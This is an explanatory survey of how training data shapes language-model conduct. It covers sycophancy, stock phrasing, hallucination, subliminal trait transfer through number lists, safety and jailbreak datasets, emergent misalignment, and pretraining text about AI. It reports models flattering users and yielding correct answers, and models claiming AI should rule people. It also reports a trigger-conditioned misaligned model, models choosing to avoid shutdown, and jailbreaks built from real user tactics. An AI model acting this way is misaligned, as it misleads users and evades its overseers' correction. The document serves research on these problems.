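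### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is the habit of telling users what they want to hear, and the usual explanation is that models learn it from comparison data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found the habit in several commercial assistants. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, a response that matched the user's views was more likely to be chosen. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic response to a correct one.

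This gives preference training a motive, so to speak, but a model might already be sycophantic before that stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, checked three models whose developers had released a checkpoint after every stage: Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, a three-billion-parameter model. They used three tests:

- **SycEval** asks maths and medical questions, then disputes the model's answers with increasing force. The score is the rate at which the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.
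- **The Perez test** presents a user who describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports. The score is how often the model sides with the user, so 50% is neutral.
- **ELEPHANT** asks for personal advice. A model judge checks whether the response validates the user, avoids direct guidance or accepts a premise it should challenge.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
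|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

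In every row, the SFT model's score was already at least 92% of the preference-trained model's. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy mostly comes from pre-training and SFT.

The evidence that SFT increases sycophancy is strong on ELEPHANT, where SFT raised every model's score by at least 27 points. It is weaker on SycEval, where all three base models scored higher than their SFT versions. A base model may give in to an objection simply because that is a likely continuation of the text. However, SmolLM3's SycEval score did rise during SFT. The checkpoint just before SFT, which had received extra training on selected text, scored 24.5%, and the SFT version scored 53.4%.

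The 92% figure also understates the effect of the later stages on the Perez test, where a neutral model would score 50%. Relative to that baseline, Tülu 3's SFT model had 83% of the preference-trained model's bias, and Olmo 3's SFT model had 68% of the final model's. Olmo 3's score rose by 13.9 points after SFT, with 2.2 points from DPO and 11.7 from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The increase from reinforcement learning is surprising because checking a maths answer doesn't reward agreement. For Olmo 3's reasoning models, this stage included chat prompts scored by a model judge. A similar judge could have rewarded agreement here, but the study didn't test this.

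Olmo 3's score rose on all three tests after preference training, accounting for three of the four increases. This fits the earlier experiment, in which training an Olmo 3 model on pairs with assumed preferences made it more sycophantic than training it on judged pairs. That experiment is better evidence of a cause than comparing checkpoints, because it changed the data and retrained the model.

Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. For each model, they computed the average difference in activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text, between answers that agree with a user and answers that don't. They then measured how far each dataset's records lay along the direction of this difference. SFT and comparison records scored about the same on average, but the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many SFT records as comparison records, and the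 four highest-scoring datasets for each model were all SFT data.

Average scores don't reliably show what DPO teaches a model, though, because DPO learns only from the difference between two responses. The chosen responses scored higher than the rejected ones for all three models, so the comparison data did encourage sycophancy.

The direction is also only a rough measure of sycophancy. It may partly measure a cheerful tone, because high-scoring datasets often involved personas and words such as "glad" and "pleased". When the researchers added the direction to a model's activations, sycophancy on 20 prompts rose by 26.5 points on a 100-point scale for SmolLM3 and 20.2 for Tülu 3, but by only 0.8 for Olmo 3.

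Even if the sycophancy enters through SFT data, it may have started in another developer's comparison data, because models that had been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. Their developers haven't released the details of that training. Removing the suspect records and retraining would be a more direct test, but the study did not do this. The results suggest that cleaning up the comparison data alone would leave much of the sycophancy in place, but they don't rule out that the comparison data contributes to it.

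### Length and stock phrases

Raters tend to prefer longer responses, and models trained on their choices write longer ones. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) found that length explained much of the improvement from reinforcement learning with a reward model, and that a reward based only on length reproduced most of that improvement. DPO can also turn a mild preference for length in the labels into a strong habit in the model.

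Developers can correct for length more easily than for phrasing because length is easier to measure. Zamaraeva and colleagues studied phrases that state a claim by rejecting an alternative, such as "rather than" and "not X but Y". Papers on language processing used "rather than" 0.13 times per 1,000 words in 2019 and 0.99 times in 2026. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol wrote papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones, it used the phrase about twice per 1,000 words.

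The researchers compared chosen and rejected responses in four public datasets, adjusting for length, to see whether raters reward these phrases. The table shows how much a phrase multiplies the odds that a response is chosen. For example, a phrase with a value of 1.37 raises a 50% chance of being chosen to 58%.

| Phrase | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) | Tülu 3 (GPT-4o) | HelpSteer2 (people) | HelpSteer3 (people) |
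|---|---|---|---|---|
| rather than | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.37 | 1.24 |
| not only X but Y | 1.39 | 1.14 | 1.41 | 1.13 |
| not X but Y | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.25 |

The people who labelled HelpSteer favoured responses containing "rather than" more strongly than the model judges did, and the model judges disfavoured those containing "not X but Y". These are correlations, and responses with such phrases may be better in other ways.

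UltraFeedback can be used to measure how instructions affect phrasing, because its developers added a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty, to the system prompt for each response. Compared with the helpfulness instruction, the honesty instruction raised the odds of "not X but Y" by 34% and of "rather than" by 15%, and lowered those of "not only X but Y" by 32%. Asking the model to state its confidence level did not raise the odds of the first two phrases. Models seem to associate correcting a claim with sounding honest, although this experiment changed only the instructions, not the training.

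The researchers then used matched sentences to test four open reward models. For example, an original sentence might read "We tested the model on new questions rather than on its training data". One altered version would stop after "questions", and another would replace the contrast with a neutral phrase of similar length, such as "from the same set of school exams". All four models scored the original above the shortened version. Adding the neutral phrase instead of the contrast produced 54% to 70% of the same gain, so most of the apparent preference for contrast was a preference for longer text. The original still scored highest, but the neutral phrase also changes the content, so the remaining gain may not come from the contrast.

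In one small test, Tülu 3 did not use "rather than" more often after preference training. When its eight-billion-parameter versions wrote papers from recent titles and abstracts, they used the phrase 0.44 times per 1,000 words after SFT, 0.22 after DPO and 0.21 at the end of training. The papers were short and contained few instances of the phrase, so this is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that Tülu 3's comparison data caused the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the habit comes from the unpublished preference data and objectives of commercial models.

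Filtering out a phrase might not remove the habit behind it. When GPT-6-sol revised its own papers, it used "rather than" less often but "X, not Y" more often.

### Facts the model didn't know

Accurate responses can still teach a model to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with short factual questions. They asked a PaLM 2 model from Google each question repeatedly, with different worked examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

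The model learned the unknown facts more slowly than the others. They did little harm if training stopped early, before the model had learned many of them. As training continued and it learned more of them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including questions about facts it had known before. One explanation is that these records teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer, as Gudibande and colleagues had warned about imitation data. The experiment used one model and very short answers, so the size of the effect in a broad chat dataset is uncertain.

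Later work looked at what the training responses should contain instead. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that a model asked an unfamiliar question tends to imitate the responses paired with unfamiliar examples in training. If those responses are admissions of not knowing, the model learns to admit it too. For *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues trained the model on its own responses to prompts that ask for facts, because even a careful human answer may contain information new to the model.

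A developer can't label the new facts in a public dataset once for every model, because one model may have learned a fact that another hasn't. Some selection methods may make the problem worse. IFD selection, for example, will probably favour records with facts the model hasn't learned, because the question then hardly helps the model predict the answer.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In the habits above, a reader could at least find the flattery, the phrase or the fact in the text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, described a case where the text contains nothing to find. Their basic experiment goes as follows:

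1. Give a model a trait, for example with a system prompt that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Have the teacher continue lists of random numbers, such as "145, 267, 389".
3. Remove every response that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This is the student.
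5. Ask the student for its favourite animal, and compare its answers with those of a control student trained on numbers from a model without the trait.

In the best-known example, a small GPT-4.1 model named the owl about 12% of the time before training and about 60% afterwards. Teacher models could also pass on traits through code and written-out reasoning, and those with harmful tendencies could pass them on through numbers. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student started from different models.

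Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the work on open models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, because OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service used in the main experiments. The effect was strong in Qwen2.5 7B, weaker in Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. In the most extreme case, about 78% of a Qwen student's answers about politicians named Donald Trump, compared with 0.06% of the control's. But training on numbers from a teacher that preferred dogs made Qwen less likely to name dogs. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though less strongly than numbers.

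The researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish number lists written by teachers with a trait from control lists. Given one list of each kind, it would rank them correctly 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, explain how such a faint signal could matter. For a response $r$ to a prompt $p$, they compare its probability with the trait prompt and with a neutral one:

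$$G(p, r) = \log P(r \mid \text{trait prompt}, p) - \log P(r \mid \text{neutral prompt}, p)$$

They average over several neutral prompts. If the trait prompt changes the teacher's outputs at all, the average of $G$ over the teacher's own responses must be positive. Suppose a teacher picks between two numbers, and the trait prompt raises the probability of the first from 50% to 52%. The average gap is then only 0.0008 per number. Over 10,000 lists of ten numbers, it adds up to 80, which is overwhelming evidence for the trait prompt, although any single list provides almost none.

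Their training runs fit this account. The gap barely predicted a single record's effect, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When they divided the records into ten groups by gap and trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the model's movement towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85. Averaging over groups removes a lot of noise, which would raise the correlations in any case.

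### Artefact or copied direction?

Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap alternative to updating every weight. LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the update. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 64,000.

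Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, varied the LoRA rank and found that transfer was weak at low ranks, peaked at an intermediate rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles) and then declined. It disappeared with full fine-tuning.

Subliminal learning also depended heavily on the system prompt. A Qwen student was trained, with Qwen's default system prompt present, on numbers generated by a model that preferred wolves. When tested with the same prompt, it named wolves in 50.4% of its answers. Without a system prompt it did so in 12.9%, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Switching off the LoRA update only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt removed most of the effect. The preference seems to have become tied to text that was present throughout training. Nief and colleagues therefore consider subliminal learning too fragile to pass on traits reliably.

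Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also saw no effect with full fine-tuning in three models, but interpret it differently. A steering vector is a direction that changes a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They computed the average change that a trait prompt causes in the teacher's activations, and found that the student's activations shifted in a similar direction during training. Removing the teacher's direction while it wrote the numbers prevented nearly all the transfer. Undoing the shift in the trained student removed more than half of the trait.

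This account explains why some preferences don't transfer. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction to Qwen's activations did not make it name the animal, and students didn't pick up the preference. It also explains why teacher and student need to share a starting model, since different models represent the same idea in different directions. On this view, full fine-tuning copies the direction too weakly to change the student's answers, though the researchers found some copying under full fine-tuning when they applied steering vectors directly to the teacher.

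The results in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) agree only in part with those of Blank and colleagues. When a teacher had an added steering vector, its students copied that vector. Students of prompted teachers showed no such copying, though they acquired the preference at least as well. The two studies may have looked for different things. Hadley and Gultepe derived their cat vector from the request "Tell me about cat", while Blank and colleagues measured the shift that the trait prompt caused on number prompts. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to learn a working steering vector from a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that students copy a single direction.

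They also tested whether the numbers have some faint meaning, as nine might to a cat-lover because cats are said to have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of the model that served as both teacher and student. This should have weakened any meaningful association, but transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. The link between owls and particular numbers therefore seems to be largely an accident of one model's weights.

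Results also differ on which models are susceptible. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1 8B, but Hadley and Gultepe, who tuned the training settings for each model, got student models that named the target animal almost every time. Ministral's apparent immunity might also depend on the settings.

Describing the effect as an artefact is compatible with describing it as a copied direction. Both groups found the effect under low-rank training but not under full fine-tuning, though they disagree about whether to expect it elsewhere. A theorem by Cloud and colleagues suggests that some risk remains, because one small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs moves a student with the same starting weights towards the teacher. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the movement will be large enough to notice. OpenAI's service also produced strong, consistent effects, but OpenAI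 didn't publish how it fine-tuned the models.

### What this means for filtering generated data

If subliminal learning is purely an artefact of LoRA, developers can avoid it by changing the training method, and those who fine-tune every weight have little reason to worry about hidden preferences in generated data. But LoRA is popular because it needs fewer computing resources, so the problem would remain for many users of public datasets. If the student copies an internal direction, developers can look for that direction in the model and remove it. Reading the records more carefully would not help under either explanation, because no individual record causes the problem.

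Hadley and Gultepe cite evidence that paraphrasing the data destroys the signal that carries a trait, but *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that traits still transferred from paraphrased data in many settings. That paper's modified training method reduced the average rise in a target animal's probability from 3.0 to 0.2 points on number data, and from 13.3 to 4.1 points on written-out reasoning from Gemma 3 4B. Liu, Dong and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far in the trait's direction, which cut the student models' share of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%.

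That penalty works only if the developer knows which trait to watch for, and even then the developer may test for the wrong thing. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, checked 30 possible answers for each student model. In 75.3% of cases, the probability of some other answer rose more than that of the teacher's preferred answer. For instance, training on numbers from a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald".

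Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, developed a method that doesn't need to know the trait. One teacher writes several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the student on each. The trait should change the weights in much the same way every time, while the changes needed for each task should vary. With $\bar{\Delta}$ as the average change in the weights and $S$ as a matrix of how much the changes vary, the estimated trait direction is

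$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

In the simplest case, the method divides each direction's average by its variance. A coding skill with an average of 10 and a variance of 100 scores 0.1, while a faint trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 scores 100. The developer can then amplify the direction to see what the model starts talking about, or remove it. In tests on Qwen2.5 7B, the method recovered animal preferences and suppressed them with almost no loss on the tasks. But the method always returns some direction, so someone still has to decide whether that direction represents a trait.

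Developers may eventually need only one trained model to identify a trait it picked up in training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student model from its weights alone. When they used a student as the text-reading part of an image generator, the generator drew the student's favourite animal more often.

Choosing a teacher from another model family is a simpler precaution, though it doesn't always work. Liu, Dong and colleagues found much weaker transfer between different models, but they cite a study in which traits passed between families through filtered agent trajectories. The precaution may also make training less effective, because there is evidence that students often learn better from text similar to their own. Magpie-Air illustrates this trade-off, since its developers tested it by fine-tuning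 the base version of the model that generated it.

The animal experiments don't settle whether an ordinary quirk of a released model would transfer this way. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) points out that most studies give the teacher its trait with a system prompt or a steering vector. Blank and colleagues found that students picked up less from teachers that, like released models, got their traits from training.

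## How do safety and value examples change a model's conduct?

Models pick up sycophancy and hidden preferences by accident, but developers also add training examples to change a model's conduct on purpose. Safety data shows which requests to decline, and other datasets show how to answer questions of value according to stated principles.

### How safety data is made

A model may refuse a routine programming question such as "How do I kill a Python process?" if most of the training prompts containing "kill" were followed by refusals. Public safety datasets therefore contain both harmful requests with refusals and similar-looking harmless requests with ordinary answers. Both kinds can be direct or adversarial. An adversarial prompt, or jailbreak, places the request in a story, a role or invented rules to get past the model's training.

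*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) introduced WildJailbreak, which contains harmful and harmless prompts in both direct and adversarial form: 50,050 direct harmful prompts, 50,050 direct harmless ones, 82,728 harmful jailbreaks and 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. GPT-4 wrote the direct prompts and GPT-3.5 wrote the responses. To make the adversarial prompts, the researchers collected tactics that real users had tried in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A program picked two to seven tactics at random, and GPT-4 or Mixtral, an open model, used them to rewrite a direct prompt. The researchers then paired each harmful jailbreak with the refusal already written for its direct version.

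WildGuardMix has similar prompts, but Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) built it to train a classifier that detects harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals. Its 86,759 training items come from generated prompts, chat logs and older hand-written safety data. For many of the generated prompts, the researchers told models to refuse in one response and comply in another. GPT-4 labelled the results, and in a check of 500 items it matched the majority of human annotators on 92% of prompt labels, 82% of response labels and 95% of refusal labels.

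WildGuardMix contains responses that an assistant should never copy, because the classifier trained on it needs bad examples to learn from. Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts but had GPT-4o write new responses. Developers can also use the classifier as a filter around another model, which in one test cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 79.8% to 2.4%.

CoCoNot (Brahman and colleagues, 2024) contains requests that a model should decline for reasons other than harm. A user might ask for a summary of a letter without attaching it, ask a text model to play a song, ask for next week's lottery numbers, or ask what the model had for breakfast. The right response is often a question or a short explanation. It also has contrasting prompts that the model should answer, and Lambert and colleagues found that such prompts helped prevent needless refusals.

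The table shows how many prompts from each dataset went into three mixtures.

| Dataset | Tülu 3 SFT | Dolci Think SFT, 7B version | Dolci Think DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot | 10,983 | 10,227 | 927 |
| WildJailbreak | 50,000 | 41,100 | 5,616 |
| WildGuardMix | 50,000 | 38,315 | 5,338 |
| Share of the mixture | 11.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% |

These datasets cover general risks, and specialised fields have had less attention. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes a newer classifier dataset in which 19,907 of the 56,653 training items concern finance, healthcare or law.

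### How many examples does it take?

A few hundred safety demonstrations make a model clearly safer. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 of them to 20,000 records from Alpaca and fine-tuned three small models on each mix. The questions came from an Anthropic dataset of attempts to provoke harmful responses, and GPT-3.5 wrote safe replies, most of them refusals. Safety improved substantially when the demonstrations made up about 3% of the data, with no significant loss on standard benchmarks. When there were too many demonstrations, the models began to refuse harmless questions, such as how to kill weeds.

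Bianchi and colleagues attribute this to too much safety data, but their added records contained few harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, so the problem may have been the balance between the two. *WildTeaming at Scale* tested this balance directly by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general records plus different parts of WildJailbreak. The table shows percentages, and lower is better in every column.

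| Safety data added | Direct harmful requests answered | Harmful jailbreaks answered | Harmless direct prompts refused | Harmless jailbreak look-alikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 71.0 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| All four parts | 3.1 | 1.7 | 8.8 | 1.6 |
| Direct prompts only | 1.9 | 57.5 | 6.4 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial prompts only | 20.8 | 2.5 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| Harmful prompts only | 5.7 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 54.4 |
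| Direct harmful prompts only | 5.0 | 58.2 | 10.4 | 2.0 |

Training on direct prompts gave little protection against jailbreaks. Without harmless prompts in its training data, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts that were written like jailbreaks, apparently because it had learned to refuse anything in that style. Its responses to harmless direct prompts worsened much less.

The researchers had first removed all refusals from the general records, because some responses refused and then complied. They also tried older public safety data, including HH-RLHF, as demonstrations, but a response that won a comparison can still be a poor example to copy. The resulting model answered 66.0% of direct harmful requests, more than with no safety data.

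Training a model to resist jailbreaks takes more data than Bianchi and colleagues needed for direct harmful requests. Adding 2,000 WildJailbreak records to 150,000 general ones helped a lot, but it took up to 60,000 jailbreak records for the model to behave correctly more than 95% of the time, where correct behavior means refusing harmful prompts and answering harmless ones.

Safety data seems to interfere little with other skills in a large mixture. When Lambert and colleagues removed it from Tülu 3's SFT mixture, the eight-billion-parameter model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 74.7, while most other scores stayed about the same. The general data probably also contains many refusals, since the model still scored 74.7 without the safety data.

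### Later training can wear safety down

Tülu 3's safety score was highest right after SFT and fell in both later stages. The table breaks down the score for the eight-billion-parameter model.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 94.7 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts and safe look-alikes) | 90.4 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| WildGuardTest (direct and adversarial) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 98.5 |
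| JailbreakTrigger (jailbreaks) | 95.8 | 87.0 | 85.5 |
| Do Anything Now (jailbreaks) | 88.3 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| WildJailbreak test (jailbreaks and look-alikes) | 86.7 | 81.1 | 78.8 |
| Average | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 |

Most of the drop in the average score came from jailbreak tests. The model got slightly better at telling unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them, so the lower average partly reflects how many of the tests give credit only for refusing. The preference data did include safety prompts, but the judging method came from UltraFeedback, whose four criteria don't include harm. A helpful answer to a disguised harmful request could therefore have won some comparisons.

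The SFT scores may also overstate safety. Two of the tests come from the same projects as the training data, the WildGuard classifier graded the responses, and Lambert and colleagues had no held-out safety test.

Later training doesn't always lower safety. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think scored 64.8 on safety after SFT, 65.3 after DPO and 68.8 after reinforcement learning. Continuing the reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 raised the score to 83.6, although the training prompts have no safety category. They don't explain the rise. Olmo 3 Think also started much lower than Tülu 3, so it had more room to improve.

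*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that users can also weaken a finished model's safety by fine-tuning it, even on ordinary data such as Alpaca or Dolly.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad response can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding demonstrations in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. For example, some said that AI should rule over people, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was about 6% on a broader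 set of questions.

Several control experiments narrowed down the cause:

- **Secure code:** training on similar requests with sound code produced no misalignment.
- **A good reason:** the responses contained the same flawed code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a security class. This produced almost no misalignment.
- **Harmful compliance:** a model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted far more of them than the insecure-code model did, but gave far fewer misaligned answers to the open questions.
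- **A trigger:** when the flawed code appeared only after a particular string in the prompt, the model was misaligned only when that string was present. Ordinary testing would miss this.

The second control is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the request differed. The model's conduct seems to depend on the kind of assistant that the whole record implies. The third control suggests that the model hadn't simply stopped refusing requests.

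Later work supports this reading. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found a pattern of activations that grew stronger after such training. In pre-training text, the same pattern was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Amplifying it made the original model misaligned, and suppressing it made the fine-tuned model behave better. Fine-tuning may therefore have made an existing character more prominent. Training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the misalignment.

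In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues added an instruction to each training record that asked for the bad behaviour, then tested the model without that instruction. This greatly reduced the behaviour's spread to other subjects, much as the security-class request had. To use the method, a developer must know what is wrong with the data.

Nearly every response in the insecure-code dataset was bad. Public mixtures contain mistakes too, but usually among many good responses, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to the effect of a few flawed responses.

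### Writing data from stated principles

Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what counted as helpful or harmless for HH-RLHF. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, Sencar, Beka and colleagues (2026) instead wrote down principles from Islamic ethics, theology and law first, then made examples that follow them. Under their framework, a response should, for instance, separate historical fact from moral judgement and show where scholars agree and where they legitimately differ. The framework doesn't prescribe one position for every question.

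Seven experts worked in three teams for about a year. They followed four steps:

1. An expert typed a question and rated responses from three models as great, acceptable or unacceptable.
2. The team kept the question only if at least one response was unacceptable.
3. An expert wrote a response, edited a model's response or adopted one unchanged, and colleagues reviewed it.
4. The researchers paired accepted responses with unacceptable ones, which produced preference data without a separate round of labelling.

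This gave 2,782 demonstrations and 5,386 preference pairs. A model translated them so that each exists in both Arabic and English. About 42% of the questions are about theology and religion, and the rest cover subjects such as politics, medicine and finance.

Sencar and colleagues started from a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and added the data to a full training pipeline with about 2.94 million demonstrations and 195,000 pairs. They trained one version without the new data, one with only the new demonstrations, and one with both the new demonstrations and the new pairs. Three senior experts compared responses to 150 new questions without knowing which model wrote each response.

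| Models compared | First preferred | Second preferred | Tie | Both failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new data / demonstrations | 14.4% | 51.3% | 19.8% | 14.4% |
| No new data / demonstrations and pairs | 12.7% | 45.8% | 22.8% | 18.8% |
| Demonstrations / demonstrations and pairs | 20.9% | 28.0% | 36.4% | 14.7% |

The demonstrations had a clear effect even though they made up only about one record in a thousand. General benchmark scores barely changed. The pairs added little, and the difference in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.166).

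The size of the improvement is less certain. Responses from the model trained on demonstrations averaged 340 words, compared with 152 without the new data, and longer responses won more often. Some of the extra length is intended, because responses are meant to include context and explanation under the framework, but we can't tell from the experiment how much of the improvement came from a general preference for long answers. The judges had also led the work on the principles and written the test questions. Their agreement, adjusted for chance, was only 0.14, though all three favoured the new data overall.

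The pairs may have contributed so little because 91% of them used an expert-written response as the chosen one, and the model had probably seen most of those texts during SFT. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found a similar pattern in political persuasion. They measured how far 835 people changed their views on political issues after reading a text. SFT on persuasive arguments made a model's texts more effective by 0.30 standard deviations, and further training on pairs from the same collection added 0.03. Both results concern pairs that largely reuse the demonstration data, so they don't show that preference data is generally weak at changing conduct.

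### What the model read before fine-tuning

A base model's training data includes many descriptions of how AI systems behave, including science fiction and research on AI risk. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether this text affects the finished assistant. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more, the researchers added generated documents, about 1% of the data, that showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other.

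Each test question gave the model a scenario and two actions, one of them misaligned but useful to an AI pursuing its own goals, such as avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the base models picked the misaligned action. The researchers had generated documents about the situations in the first set of questions, but not about those in the second.

| Text about AI in pre-training | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
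|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad conduct added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good conduct added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same fine-tuning on Dolci Instruct's 2.15 million demonstrations and 270,000 preference pairs, both of which included safety data. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model that had been trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model that had been trained on text about good conduct.

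The effect didn't persist in every case. After fine-tuning, the model that had been trained on extra documents about bad conduct was less misaligned than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make a bad behaviour easier to remove later. The test measures which of two written options a small model picks, and a model acting on a real task might behave differently.

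Part of the gap may come from what Dolci's safety data covers. WildJailbreak, WildGuardMix and CoCoNot mostly deal with user requests, while the test is about what an AI would do with its own opportunities to deceive people or gain power. Two million demonstrations did not remove the difference from pre-training, but the experiment didn't include fine-tuning data written for situations where an AI has such opportunities.
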